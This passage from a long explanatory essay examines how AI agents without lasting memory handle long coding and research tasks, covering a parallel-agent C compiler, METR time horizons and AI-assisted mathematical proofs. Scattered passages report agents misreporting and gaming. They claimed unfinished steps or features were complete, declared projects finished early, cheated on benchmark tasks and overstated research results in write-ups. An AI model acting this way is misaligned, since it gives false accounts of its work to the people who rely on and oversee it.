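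1. The harness gives the model an empty context window and loads the standing instructions, which explain the project and where its files are.
2. The agent reads the progress file and the recent Git messages to find out what earlier sessions finished.
3. It starts the program and runs the existing tests, in case the last session broke something without noting it.
4. It picks one feature that doesn't pass yet.
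5. It writes the code and tries it out. For a web application, it can operate a browser as a user would.
6. It updates the flag and the progress file, saves the code in Git with a message, and stops.

Engineers arrived at these rules by watching agents fail without them. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents* describes how some agents tried to build too much at once, ran out of context halfway and left broken code with no explanation. In later sessions, some agents saw how much already existed and declared the whole project finished. Others marked features as complete without checking that they worked from start to finish. The team kept the feature list in JSON, a strict data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite a file in that format.

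### Compaction

A single session can also outgrow its context window, which has to hold every file the agent opens, every command it runs and all the output. The harness then compacts the contents into a summary of the goal, the decisions so far and the open problems, perhaps keeping the last few messages unchanged. Cutting 200,000 tokens to 2,000 removes 99 percent of the text, although much of it was probably test output that nobody will need again.

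The loss grows when a job needs several compactions, because each summary draws on the one before. If a detail has a 90 percent chance of surviving each compaction, its chance of surviving ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. A note in a file stays the same, so a session in the second week can read exactly what a session wrote on the first day. But the note only helps if one agent thinks the detail is worth writing down and a later one opens the file. Failed attempts are especially easy to lose, because they don't appear in the finished code.

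Some models also work differently as the context window fills. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared its context limit, which the engineers called "context anxiety." They changed the harness to clear the context and start afresh. Anthropic gives this as an example of a fix that a better model can make obsolete, so harnesses need regular revision, as J.C.'s system of aids did.

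Developers can also train a model to manage its own context. *SWE-MeM* (2026) trained two fairly small models this way, and they solved 43.4 and 60.2 percent of a standard set of real software problems, more than with existing memory management methods. The amnesic woman in Phoenix needed two months to form the habit of checking her datebook, but a developer can train such a habit into a model's weights before freezing them, so the model has it at the start of every session.

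### A C compiler in nearly 2,000 sessions

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published by Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini in February 2026, describes a project in which 16 agents were assigned to write a C compiler from scratch. A C compiler translates source code written in C into instructions a processor can run. The agents all used Claude Opus 4.6 and had no internet access. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they used 2 billion input tokens and generated 140 million output tokens, at a cost of just under $20,000.

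The compiler had about 100,000 lines. It could build Linux for three processor families, along with large programs such as the database PostgreSQL, and it passed 99 percent of the tests in most standard compiler test suites. The project averaged about $10 and 50 lines of finished code per session. The agents wrote enough to fill a million-token context window 140 times. At roughly ten tokens a line, the finished code alone would about fill one, so no session could have held the whole project.

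The agents coordinated through files. Each had its own copy of the code and claimed a task by writing a small text file into a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the second to choose another. When an agent finished, it merged in the others' changes, uploaded its own and deleted the claim, and the harness started a new session. No agent was in charge. Each usually took the next most obvious problem, and an agent stuck on a bug often kept a running list of failed approaches.

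Carlini put most of the effort into the tests and the agents' environment. Agents spent a lot of time in each session working out where the project stood, so Carlini told them to keep detailed progress files. The tests printed only a few lines to save space in the context window, and logged each error on one line so that an agent could search for it. The tests also had a quick option that ran only 1 or 10 percent of them, because the model doesn't track time and would otherwise run tests for hours.

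Progress stalled in three places, the first being the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Until then the agents could divide up hundreds of separate failing tests or small projects, but the kernel was one large task, so all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established compiler, to compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler for the rest. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault lay in the files the new compiler had handled, and the agents could narrow it down. Each agent could then work on different bugs in different files.

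The second problem came near the end, when new features kept breaking old ones. Carlini added automatic checks that stopped agents from submitting code that broke existing features. This helped, but Carlini still couldn't fix several of the compiler's faults, because repairs often broke something else.

The agents never got the new compiler to produce a small enough version of the code that Linux needs to start on ordinary PCs. That code has to fit within 32 kilobytes, and the compiler's version took up more than 60, so the compiler hands that step to GCC. The new compiler's own assembler and linker, which do the last stages of turning code into a program, were still faulty. The programs it produced ran slower than those GCC produced with all its optimisations turned off.

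Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the code. Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* quotes Lattner's view that it resembled "a competent textbook implementation," of the sort a strong undergraduate team might write. That is impressive for two weeks' work, but the agents could rely heavily on old knowledge. Many textbooks and public repositories cover compilers, which the model had learned about before Anthropic froze its weights. The project shows that such knowledge plus files can produce a large piece of software. It is weaker evidence about whether agents can build a design that nobody has tried before.

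Carlini also supplied some of the learning that the agents lacked by noticing which mistakes recurred over many sessions and writing tests for them. Angie's staff did something similar when they remembered each project's history for her. Without such a person, the agents would have had to notice the patterns themselves, even though each session covered only a small part of the work.

Still, models with better fixed weights could do considerably more. Carlini had given the same project to earlier models. Opus 4.5 could write a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. Opus 4.6 could write one that did, though it had no more lasting learning than Opus 4.5. So at least some of the failures that seemed to come from agents' lack of memory in 2025 came from the model's limited skill.

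### Fourteen versions of one program

The compiler had one fixed goal, but real software has to keep changing. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tests how agents handle such changes in 69 projects of 5 to 15 steps each. Each step takes several hours of engineering and starts from the code the agent left after the previous step, including its mistakes. In most projects, the agent is also asked to keep a handoff note.

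One of the projects concerns Ethereum, a blockchain whose rules change at scheduled upgrades. The agent first writes a tool in C that processes transactions under the original rules, then updates it for 13 later sets of rules, with two hours for each version and no internet access. Some upgrades add operations, and others change the price of operations the agent has already programmed, so it has to find and revise its old code without breaking the rest. Hidden tests check more than 33,000 cases across the 14 versions.

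Nine models tried the project four times each. Three of the 36 attempts passed every step, two by Claude Opus 5.5 and one by GPT-6.1 Sol, and each took 6.4 to 7.5 hours. Between 13 and 16 attempts passed each step for the first seven versions, but only 3 to 6 did for the last three, which introduce difficult cryptography among other things. The reference solution is about 7,900 lines, so a model could read all of it at once. This makes the project a weaker test than the compiler of whether models can handle a large program, but a better test of whether they can revise one repeatedly without human intervention.

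Agents completed whole projects much less often than they passed single steps. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, passed 56.8 percent of steps but completed every step in only 18.5 percent of its attempts. Of the 69 projects, 38 were not solved by any model. A project usually had eight steps, and if a model had an independent 56.8 percent chance of passing each one, it would pass all eight about 1 percent of the time. The actual rate is far higher because successes cluster. Agents passed the next step 70.2 percent of the time after a pass but only 14.1 percent of the time after a failure.

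That gap may arise because mistakes carry forward in the code and spoil later steps, or because some projects are hard from beginning to end. An experiment that starts each step from a correct solution would help separate these explanations, and Zeng and colleagues list it as future work.

In 52 percent of failed steps, the agent reported that the step was complete and mentioned no problem. In another 26 percent, it named a failing check or a missing feature and stopped anyway, typically with more than an hour left. Only 12 percent came within five minutes of the time limit, so most did not fail for lack of time. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents asked to build other agents also claimed to have finished when their own records showed otherwise. In both cases, the agents mainly failed to judge whether their work was good enough. Lasting learning could help, since an engineer who remembered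 making similar mistakes might be more careful, but so could better training before release. All nine models had fixed weights, yet the share of steps that failed despite a report of completion ranged from 26 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 82 percent for Grok 4.7.

### Why software suits this way of working

An agent can use a function it wrote in an earlier session without remembering how it wrote it. Molaison's half-finished crosswords worked the same way. In software, a large part of the record is the work itself, whereas the notes kept in most other jobs describe the work and can be wrong or incomplete.

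Tests catch many of the errors in notes. If an agent wrongly records in the progress file that a feature works, a test can reveal the mistake in seconds, before the next session builds on it. Automatic tests also run without the agent having to remember them. Charles, one of the amnesic men in Toronto, didn't read his notes regularly, but an automatic check stops an agent from submitting broken code even if the agent hasn't read why the check exists. Agents that run shops have far fewer such checks.

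However, tests only protect what they cover. In one of Zeng and colleagues' projects, an agent had to write software that lays out web pages. Its program passed every public test but got the size of one type of element wrong. Only two public tests covered that type, compared with 22 hidden ones. Agents that wrote their own tests often built the same misunderstanding into both the code and the test. In successful attempts, agents tended to compare their results with something independent, such as an official test suite or the original program. Carlini used GCC in the same way.

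Companies already build products this way. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) reports a talk by Brian Yang of OpenAI about ChatGPT's advertising product, which the company built in six weeks with no code written by people. Yang described several layers of testing and engineers who managed the agents and reviewed their changes in batches. The problems included sloppy code and unsafe actions by agents. The project shows that agents can do all the coding, but not that they could do it without human help, because people reviewed the work throughout and could carry knowledge from week to week.

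### What did not carry over

Carlini's agents often wrote functions that already existed. A programmer who had worked on the compiler for two weeks would probably have remembered the existing function, but an agent in a new session had to suspect it existed and search for it. Carlini gave one agent the job of finding and merging duplicates, which cleaned up the code but didn't stop agents in later sessions from adding new duplicates.

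The breakages near the end suggest that the agents also lost track of how parts of the compiler depended on one another. The code shows what each part does, but often not how other parts rely on it. Someone who has spent a day repairing the damage from a careless change tends to remember that dependency. An agent can record it in a note or a good test, but only if an earlier session recognized that it mattered. The breakages could also have come from ordinary lack of skill, since people break large programs too, and nobody compared the agents with a version that could remember.

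The agents also carried over little of a plan from one session to the next. Carlini had no method for managing long-term goals, and agents that each take the next obvious problem are unlikely to stop and redesign something that will cause trouble in a month. However, one agent's job was to criticise the design as an experienced programmer would and make structural changes. Carlini judged the final code reasonable but nowhere near as good as an expert's.

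Sometimes the record from earlier sessions passed on a mistake. In another project from *Multi-step SWE*, a DeepSeek model saw its program return an error value where the documentation called for zero. It accepted this because the code from the previous step did the same, and it stopped with more than three hours left. The program's author might have remembered that the earlier version was a guess, but the later session had only the code, where the guess looked the same as everything else.

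### How long a task agents can finish

The best-known measure of what agents can do comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person, then finds the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls this the 50 percent time horizon. The time horizon does not measure how long an agent works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

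METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the agent's horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. If k is 1, an agent with a 12-hour horizon succeeds 80 percent of the time only on tasks of up to three hours. The curve also hides a lot of variety. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

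The time horizon of AI models has grown quickly. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts it at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. METR added much longer tasks in November 2026, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

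The exact figures are much less certain than the trend. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, mainly because METR had so few long tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks at that stage took people 16 hours or more. It also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three estimates reliable.

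Two outside analyses examined the statistics. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks get only slightly harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes, and much harder beyond that. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

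METR also counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a long task. A true multi-hour task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. By this standard, much of the compiler project consisted of many short tasks. The project stalled at the Linux kernel, where the work was hard to divide, and progressed again once Carlini found a way to divide it.

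The tasks also have clear goals that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on new tasks that required judgment. For example, METR asked the models to design evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

### Newcomers and people who know the project

The people METR hires start each task with little or no background. METR says that its two-hour tasks are best thought of as what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, and that somebody who already knew the project would often be quicker. So an agent with a time horizon of a working week can't necessarily replace a week of an experienced engineer's work on a familiar program. This is the most important caveat for the question of lasting learning, because an agent with fixed weights can build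 up experience of a particular project only through its files.

Unfamiliar code is not in itself a great obstacle. In *Multi-step SWE*, agents did better when they started with somebody else's program than when they had to build their own:

| Type of project | Starting point | Attempts that passed every step, all nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Making a library faster | Existing library | 15.0% |
| Moving an application to newer tools | Existing application | 13.9% |
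| Adding features from a real project's later releases | Usually empty or a bare outline | 5.1% |
| Following successive versions of a standard or tool | Specification only | 2.9% |

This comparison isn't entirely fair, because agents starting from nothing had to write a whole system first, sometimes tens of thousands of lines, while those with an existing program could often check their results against the original. The table also has no scores for the people who maintain these programs, who might have done much better than the agents.

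Figures from inside AI companies come closer to ordinary work, where tasks depend on a company's own code and earlier decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and failed 75 percent of the complex coding tasks involved in running its models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such internal results with benchmark estimates of how long a task the same models can complete. At 80 percent reliability, the benchmark estimate was 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

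That gap is large, but unfamiliarity is only one possible cause. Internal tasks are also vaguer and harder to check, and critics have questioned the general index of AI ability that Naam used to estimate the benchmark horizons. The figures also don't separate agents that had good notes about the company's code from those that had none.

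## Mathematical proofs and AI research by current models

In autumn 2026, AI systems settled three of the best-known open problems in mathematics: the Riemann hypothesis, the exponent of matrix multiplication and the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. In the same months, released models did poorly when researchers asked them to invent a new way of training AI. This contrast might show where a lack of lasting learning matters, since human experts in both fields spend years learning what tends to work. The developers have disclosed little about how the systems produced the three proofs, so some less famous results, whose workings are public, are better evidence.

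All three proofs rely at least partly on Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a small program, the kernel, can check every step. A library called Mathlib supplies standard definitions and theorems. The kernel doesn't check whether a theorem means what its author intended, so people still have to read the statement. This is usually manageable because the statement can be a few lines long even when the proof is very long.

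### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function starts from the sum ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers s. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function's zeros, the values of s where it equals zero, have a real part between 0 and 1. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that this real part is always ½, so that these zeros all lie on one vertical line, the critical line. The positions of the zeros determine how far the number of primes up to x can differ from a smooth estimate. If the hypothesis holds, the error is never much larger than √x.

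On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof produced with Claude. It also covers the same question for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of relatives of the zeta function. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three stages:

1. For any small ε, arithmetic puts a ceiling of x^(1/2 + 9ε) on a certain sum over primes. The ceiling holds for every x between Y and Y^(3/2), and Y can be as large as one likes.
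2. Analysis shows that a zero to the right of the critical line would break through the ceiling somewhere in such a range, so no zero lies there.
3. A symmetry of the function pairs every zero on the left of the line with one on the right, so the left side is empty too.

Alpöge did not publish a conventional paper. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the written proof took up more than 250,000 pages. The Lean version has 17 million lines.

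Volunteers checked the proof in about a day, though nobody could have read all of it in that time. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how they did it. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts had examined it. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that the final theorem exactly matched Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one of the independent checkers checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

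In his statement, quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge credits Claude with much of the later work. He had the idea of combining two quite different techniques that already worked together in a simpler setting, and he steered the work to a similar situation for the real problem. An older proof of a related result relies on multiplicity, the number of times a value repeats as a root, which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Claude suggested imitating it with a chain of about √X theta lifts, where X is the length of the sum over primes. A theta lift turns one kind of highly symmetric function into another, and Alpöge expected the length of the chain to astonish other mathematicians.

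*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Williams also reports that Tao more recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. The compiler that Carlini's agents wrote did not show whether AI could build something with no textbook to follow. In mathematics it evidently can, though here an expert supplied the starting idea.

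### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Matrices are tables of numbers, and the schoolbook way of multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix reduces the total to about n^2.81, since log₂ 7 is about 2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the lowest power that any method can approach. It can't be less than 2, because the answer has n² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. By 2024 researchers had found methods with an exponent of about 2.371.

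An OpenAI model has now shown that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is 9/4, or 2.25. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes a two-part proof. On 2 October OpenAI released a method that reaches 9/4 over the complex numbers. Rafael Pass then gave an independent proof, and Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam obtained the same bound for every field, meaning every number system with the usual four operations. By the end of the month, Shpilka (2026) had published *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* to help other researchers follow the argument.

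The second part, a 111-page paper of 24 November, proves by contradiction that no method can do better. If a faster algorithm existed, one could use it repeatedly to shrink a type of network that tests whether the words in a list are all different. Eventually the network would fall below a minimum that companion papers establish, which is impossible.

The Lean proof covers the value of the exponent over every field, for programs that add, subtract and multiply. The paper also allows division, but Strassen showed in 1973 that this does not change the exponent over infinite fields. The Lean proof matters because OpenAI's papers without one are not all reliable. The company calls the collection "raw research data," and in October it withdrew three papers in another area because of a sign error. None of the three had a Lean proof.

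### Exotic four-dimensional spheres

Topologists treat two spaces as the same if one can turn into the other by continuous stretching and bending. A stricter standard also requires the change to be smooth, with no creases. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture held that any smooth space that is the same as the four-dimensional sphere under the first standard is also the same under the second. *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) lists it alongside related cases that have been solved: Stephen Smale solved the case of five or more dimensions in 1961, Michael Freedman the continuous version in four dimensions in 1982, and Grigori Perelman the three-dimensional case in 2002–2003.

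An internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in six papers dated 4 December 2026. It constructed "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. The papers argue that there are infinitely many such spheres. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof establishes that one exists. One is enough to disprove the conjecture, and according to a separate public build, Lean accepted the proof.

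The model found two routes to the result. One uses monopoles, solutions to equations that mathematicians borrowed from physics, and is the one with a Lean proof. The other uses "lasagna modules," which Kim Morrison, Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich had defined earlier. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, says the second proof follows a programme that Morrison helped develop, and has started a project to formalise it in Lean. So the model relied on tools that people had built over several years, as a human mathematician would, but it had to work out how to use them.

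### What the developers have not disclosed

Alpöge's timeline for the Riemann proof covers 41 days, from a related OpenAI result on 6 October to the proof of the generalised hypothesis on 16 November. Claude may not have worked for all 41 days, and more than one copy may have contributed. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge has not revealed how much of Anthropic's computing power the project used. The published accounts also leave out what notes Claude kept, how many attempts ran in parallel and whether anyone updated its weights during the project.

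OpenAI has disclosed a little more, but only about its October release as a whole. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the results to an internal frontier model. The company gave this model about 4,000 problems and published 722 papers in 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI has not disclosed whether that was true of the matrix result. It also has not disclosed the working time, notes, parallel attempts or any weight changes behind the matrix proofs or the exotic spheres.

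At roughly ten tokens a line, the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof would fill a million-token context window 170 times, so no single window could have held it all. Results had to be carried from one stretch of work to the next, and the Lean library alone could have done this. It consists of 175,187 modules averaging about 97 lines each, and an agent can use a theorem from another module by reading its statement, without knowing the proof. This is more reliable than reusing a function in a program, because Lean's kernel guarantees that the theorem holds as stated.

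But updated weights could have stored some of the experience instead, since developers know how to train a model on a single problem. The three proofs therefore don't establish what systems with static weights can do.

### Two thirds of the zeros in 54 hours

In August 2026 Anthropic published an earlier and smaller result on the same zeros, showing that at least two thirds of them are distinct and lie on the critical line. Anthropic also published a detailed history of how Claude found the result, *How the two-thirds argument was found*. The November proof has superseded the result, but the history is much more useful for judging what a system can do with notes. It is Claude's own account, which Claude rewrote from the logs without human editing. It describes written briefs, files and messages, and its chapter on how the session ran mentions no weight updates.

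One copy of Claude, the coordinator, held a single conversation with a person over 54 hours across three days. It did almost no mathematics itself. It launched 60 other copies, of which 58 ran, and each saw only a written brief and the files it was told to read. When a copy finished, the coordinator usually read its closing message, told the person the result and decided what to try next, much as Angie ran her staff meetings.

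The coordinator began with a list of 106 ideas, each with a paragraph of explanation, left by about 1,000 short-lived agents in an earlier session. It judged that none was a partial proof and gave the list to new agents so that they would not repeat those ideas. The first two waves of agents still all ran into the same obstacle, and the coordinator told the person that they had only rediscovered what experts already believed. A mathematician who had worked through the earlier session might have skipped some of this. However, the agents started on thirteen approaches within half an hour, so repeating the work took little time.

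The useful idea came from one of these failures. An agent called R4 had found that a mathematical object it needed to be positive was partly negative. The coordinator reported this but did nothing more for twelve hours. When the person asked for new directions, the coordinator proposed using the negative part to count zeros off the line, and gave R4's files to a new agent, E2. E2 found that this plan didn't work but the reverse did, and after three and a half hours it had an argument that at least half of the zeros are on the line.

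The last step of that argument is short. Zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs. In a stretch with N zeros, let D be the number of distinct zeros on the line and P the number of pairs off it, so that N ≥ D + 2P. From the primes alone, E2 could build a matrix and estimate n₊, the number of directions in which it is positive. Each distinct zero on the line adds at most one such direction. A pair off the line also adds at most one, although it counts as two zeros, so n₊ ≤ D + P. Putting the two inequalities together gives

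D ≥ 2n₊ − N.

E2 showed that n₊ is at least about three quarters of N, which makes D at least about half of N.

The coordinator first replied that the claim was probably wrong. It sent three agents to look for errors in different parts of the proof and told them not to read one another's reports. They found one real gap and a way to repair it. The person then asked for two thirds, and the coordinator gave the problem to another agent, E2-pairs, and suggested a method, but E2-pairs found a different one. It saved a new inequality and a five-line proof to disk, and four minutes later an infrastructure error stopped the run mid-sentence. The coordinator read the file, checked the proof and restarted the agent, which finished the argument in eleven minutes.

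A human mathematician would have remembered the inequality without the file, but once the agent had written it down, losing the run set the work back very little. The coordinator also made some memory mistakes. It credited one agent with a repair that another had proposed, and the error got into the draft paper. The error did not affect the mathematics and was found in a later study of the logs.

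By Claude's account, 2 of the 60 launches were sources of the central ideas, 30 were failed or unused attempts on the hypothesis itself, and 13 were checks. The person's prompts were mostly one line long and contained little mathematics, but they set the direction. The resulting paper, Claude (2026), credits Jarred Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation, and Ralph Furman and Alpöge with studying the result and putting it in context. So the agents produced new mathematics over two days by passing files to one another. Two days is still short compared with a PhD, though, and a single conversation provided continuity throughout.

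### A fixed model with a growing store

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses a simpler kind of external memory. Novikov and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop that needs only a starting program and an automatic way of scoring it:

1. The harness picks some of the better programs from a store and puts them in the model's context window with their scores.
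2. The model, a version of Gemini with fixed weights, proposes a change.
3. The harness runs the new program and scores it.
4. If the program is good enough, or usefully different from the others, it goes into the store and can serve as an example later.

In the notation for learning systems, θ stays fixed and s grows. The model retains no memory of earlier rounds, but it doesn't need any because its later inputs include the best results so far.

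AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Using Strassen's algorithm twice takes 49, and nobody had improved on that in this setting for 56 years. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75 percent of cases and beat it in about 20 percent. It also made one of the programs used to train Gemini 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by about 1 percent. This is a very narrow kind of AI research, because the engineers had already decided which program to improve and how to measure success.

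Novikov and colleagues also tried the system without the store, so that the model always started from the original program, and the results were clearly worse. A growing store can therefore partly substitute for experience when attempts can be ranked by a single number. It helps less with understanding why an attempt failed, since it mainly keeps programs that did well.

### Training the weights on one problem

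Other systems change their weights while they work on a problem. AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, writes proofs in Lean. For a hard problem, it can generate a very large number of variants, such as special cases and simpler versions, try to prove them, and train on the proofs that Lean accepts. It gradually gets better at that type of problem before it solves the original. Hubert and colleagues (2025) report in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* that AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, after two to three days on each.

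On a collection of past Olympiad problems, AlphaProof solved about 44 percent by search alone and about 58 percent with training on each problem. On a set of university competition problems, this training raised the share solved from about 39 to 56 percent. But the training used up to 500 days of one chip's time per problem, about 1,000 times the 12 hours used for search alone. A longer search would probably have solved some of the additional problems without any weight updates.

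*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2026) has a better comparison. The method trains a small LoRA correction to an openly available model with 120 billion weights, using the model's own attempts at a single problem and giving extra reward for the very best ones. Like AlphaEvolve, it keeps a store of good solutions and starts new attempts from them. One problem was to write a fast program for a calculation used in models of protein structure. With both the store and the weight updates, the best program took about 1,200 microseconds, compared with about 1,370 for the best human entry.

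The researchers then removed one part at a time. With the store but fixed weights, the best program took about 2,060 microseconds. With weight updates but no store, it took about 5,300, hardly better than the same number of independent attempts with neither. Adding the updates to the store cut the time by about 40 percent. These results come from one problem and one model, but they suggest that a record of good attempts can matter more than changing the weights. They also suggest that adding weight updates can be enough to beat the best human result when the store alone falls short.

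Neither system learns on the job as a new employee does, because it trains on a single problem and then returns to its original weights for the next one. The training also depends on automatic scoring, either by the Lean proof checker or by a timer. A company could not use the same method to teach an agent which clients dislike long emails unless someone first found a way to score every attempt.

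### Inventing a training method

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on something closer to a real research project. It asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups.

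Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method from their training, so their scores don't measure how well they would have invented it. But their failure suggests that the older models lacked more than the key idea, since otherwise models that knew it should have had little trouble. The newer models may not have known how to get the method to work, but they could run experiments to find out.

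Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions that human researchers had studied but not yet published work on. The agents did all the engineering by themselves, but the human researchers rejected both results. Those researchers may have been strict judges, since they had already answered the questions in their own way, and two questions are a very small sample. Still, the agents could evidently carry out a project without producing research that specialists would accept, much like the models that designed evaluations for METR.

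### Memory, cheap checks and judgement

A lack of lasting learning could explain these failures. Someone who has trained models for years has seen many promising ideas fail, and often knows which early results won't last. Agents that begin a project without this experience may spend their budget on ideas that an expert would drop in the first week. Notes from the current project wouldn't help much, because the relevant experience comes from earlier projects.

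But the agents in the two-thirds campaign also had no experience of earlier projects beyond their training and a file of failed ideas, and they still found something new. They could make 30 wrong attempts because each took only a few hours of computing and other agents could look for the error. Trial and error was even easier for AlphaEvolve and the single-problem trainers because every attempt received an automatic score.

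The cost of each check seems to matter more than whether a field has checkable answers, since Epoch AI's task also had a measurable result. If testing a new training method takes a $20 run, which is cheap for the field, $5,000 pays for 250 tests. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* used about 25,600 attempts on a single problem. With only 250 tests, a researcher has to choose carefully what to try. Small experiments can also mislead, because a method that helps a small model may not help a large one, whereas a proof that Lean accepts is still correct when somebody uses it in a bigger project.

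The results from Kirgis and colleagues are harder to explain by cost. Their agents finished the engineering, but people who then judged the research as a whole objected to it. Poor judgement about what to investigate, or about what the evidence supports, would explain this better. It would also fit the inflated write-ups in Epoch AI's study and the coding agents that reported unfinished steps as complete. In the two-thirds campaign, the coordinator partly made up for this weakness by sending other agents to try to refute its agents' claims. Such checking is easier in mathematics, where a single wrong step is enough to reject a proof, than in a study whose main fault is an uninteresting question.

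Judgement and lasting learning overlap as explanations, because people acquire much of their judgement from experience. However, a developer can train a model on records of many past projects before release, so only the judgement that comes from the current project has to develop during use. The studies by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues don't distinguish between these two kinds of judgement.

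The contrast is also smaller than it looks, because the famous proofs are the successes from a much larger number of attempts. If each group of papers in OpenAI's October release stands for roughly one problem, the model produced publishable results on about 9 percent of the 4,000 it received. An agent with a 9 percent chance of success on each research project would fail at three out of three about 75 percent of the time, and Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues set only three tasks between them. This comparison is rough, because the problems are not equally hard and OpenAI used an internal model that may be stronger than the released ones. Even so, three failures are weak evidence about what AI research agents could do across thousands of attempts if somebody could pick out the good results.

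On this evidence, easy and reliable checking explains more of the contrast than lasting learning. AlphaEvolve improved on human results with fixed weights because it could score every attempt, while Epoch AI's newer models fell short even though their weights already contained knowledge of the method they needed. A fairer test of lasting learning would give the same model several related research projects in a row, once with good notes from the earlier projects and once with weight updates from them. Specialists would then judge the results without knowing which were which.

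## AI agents that run shops and play long games

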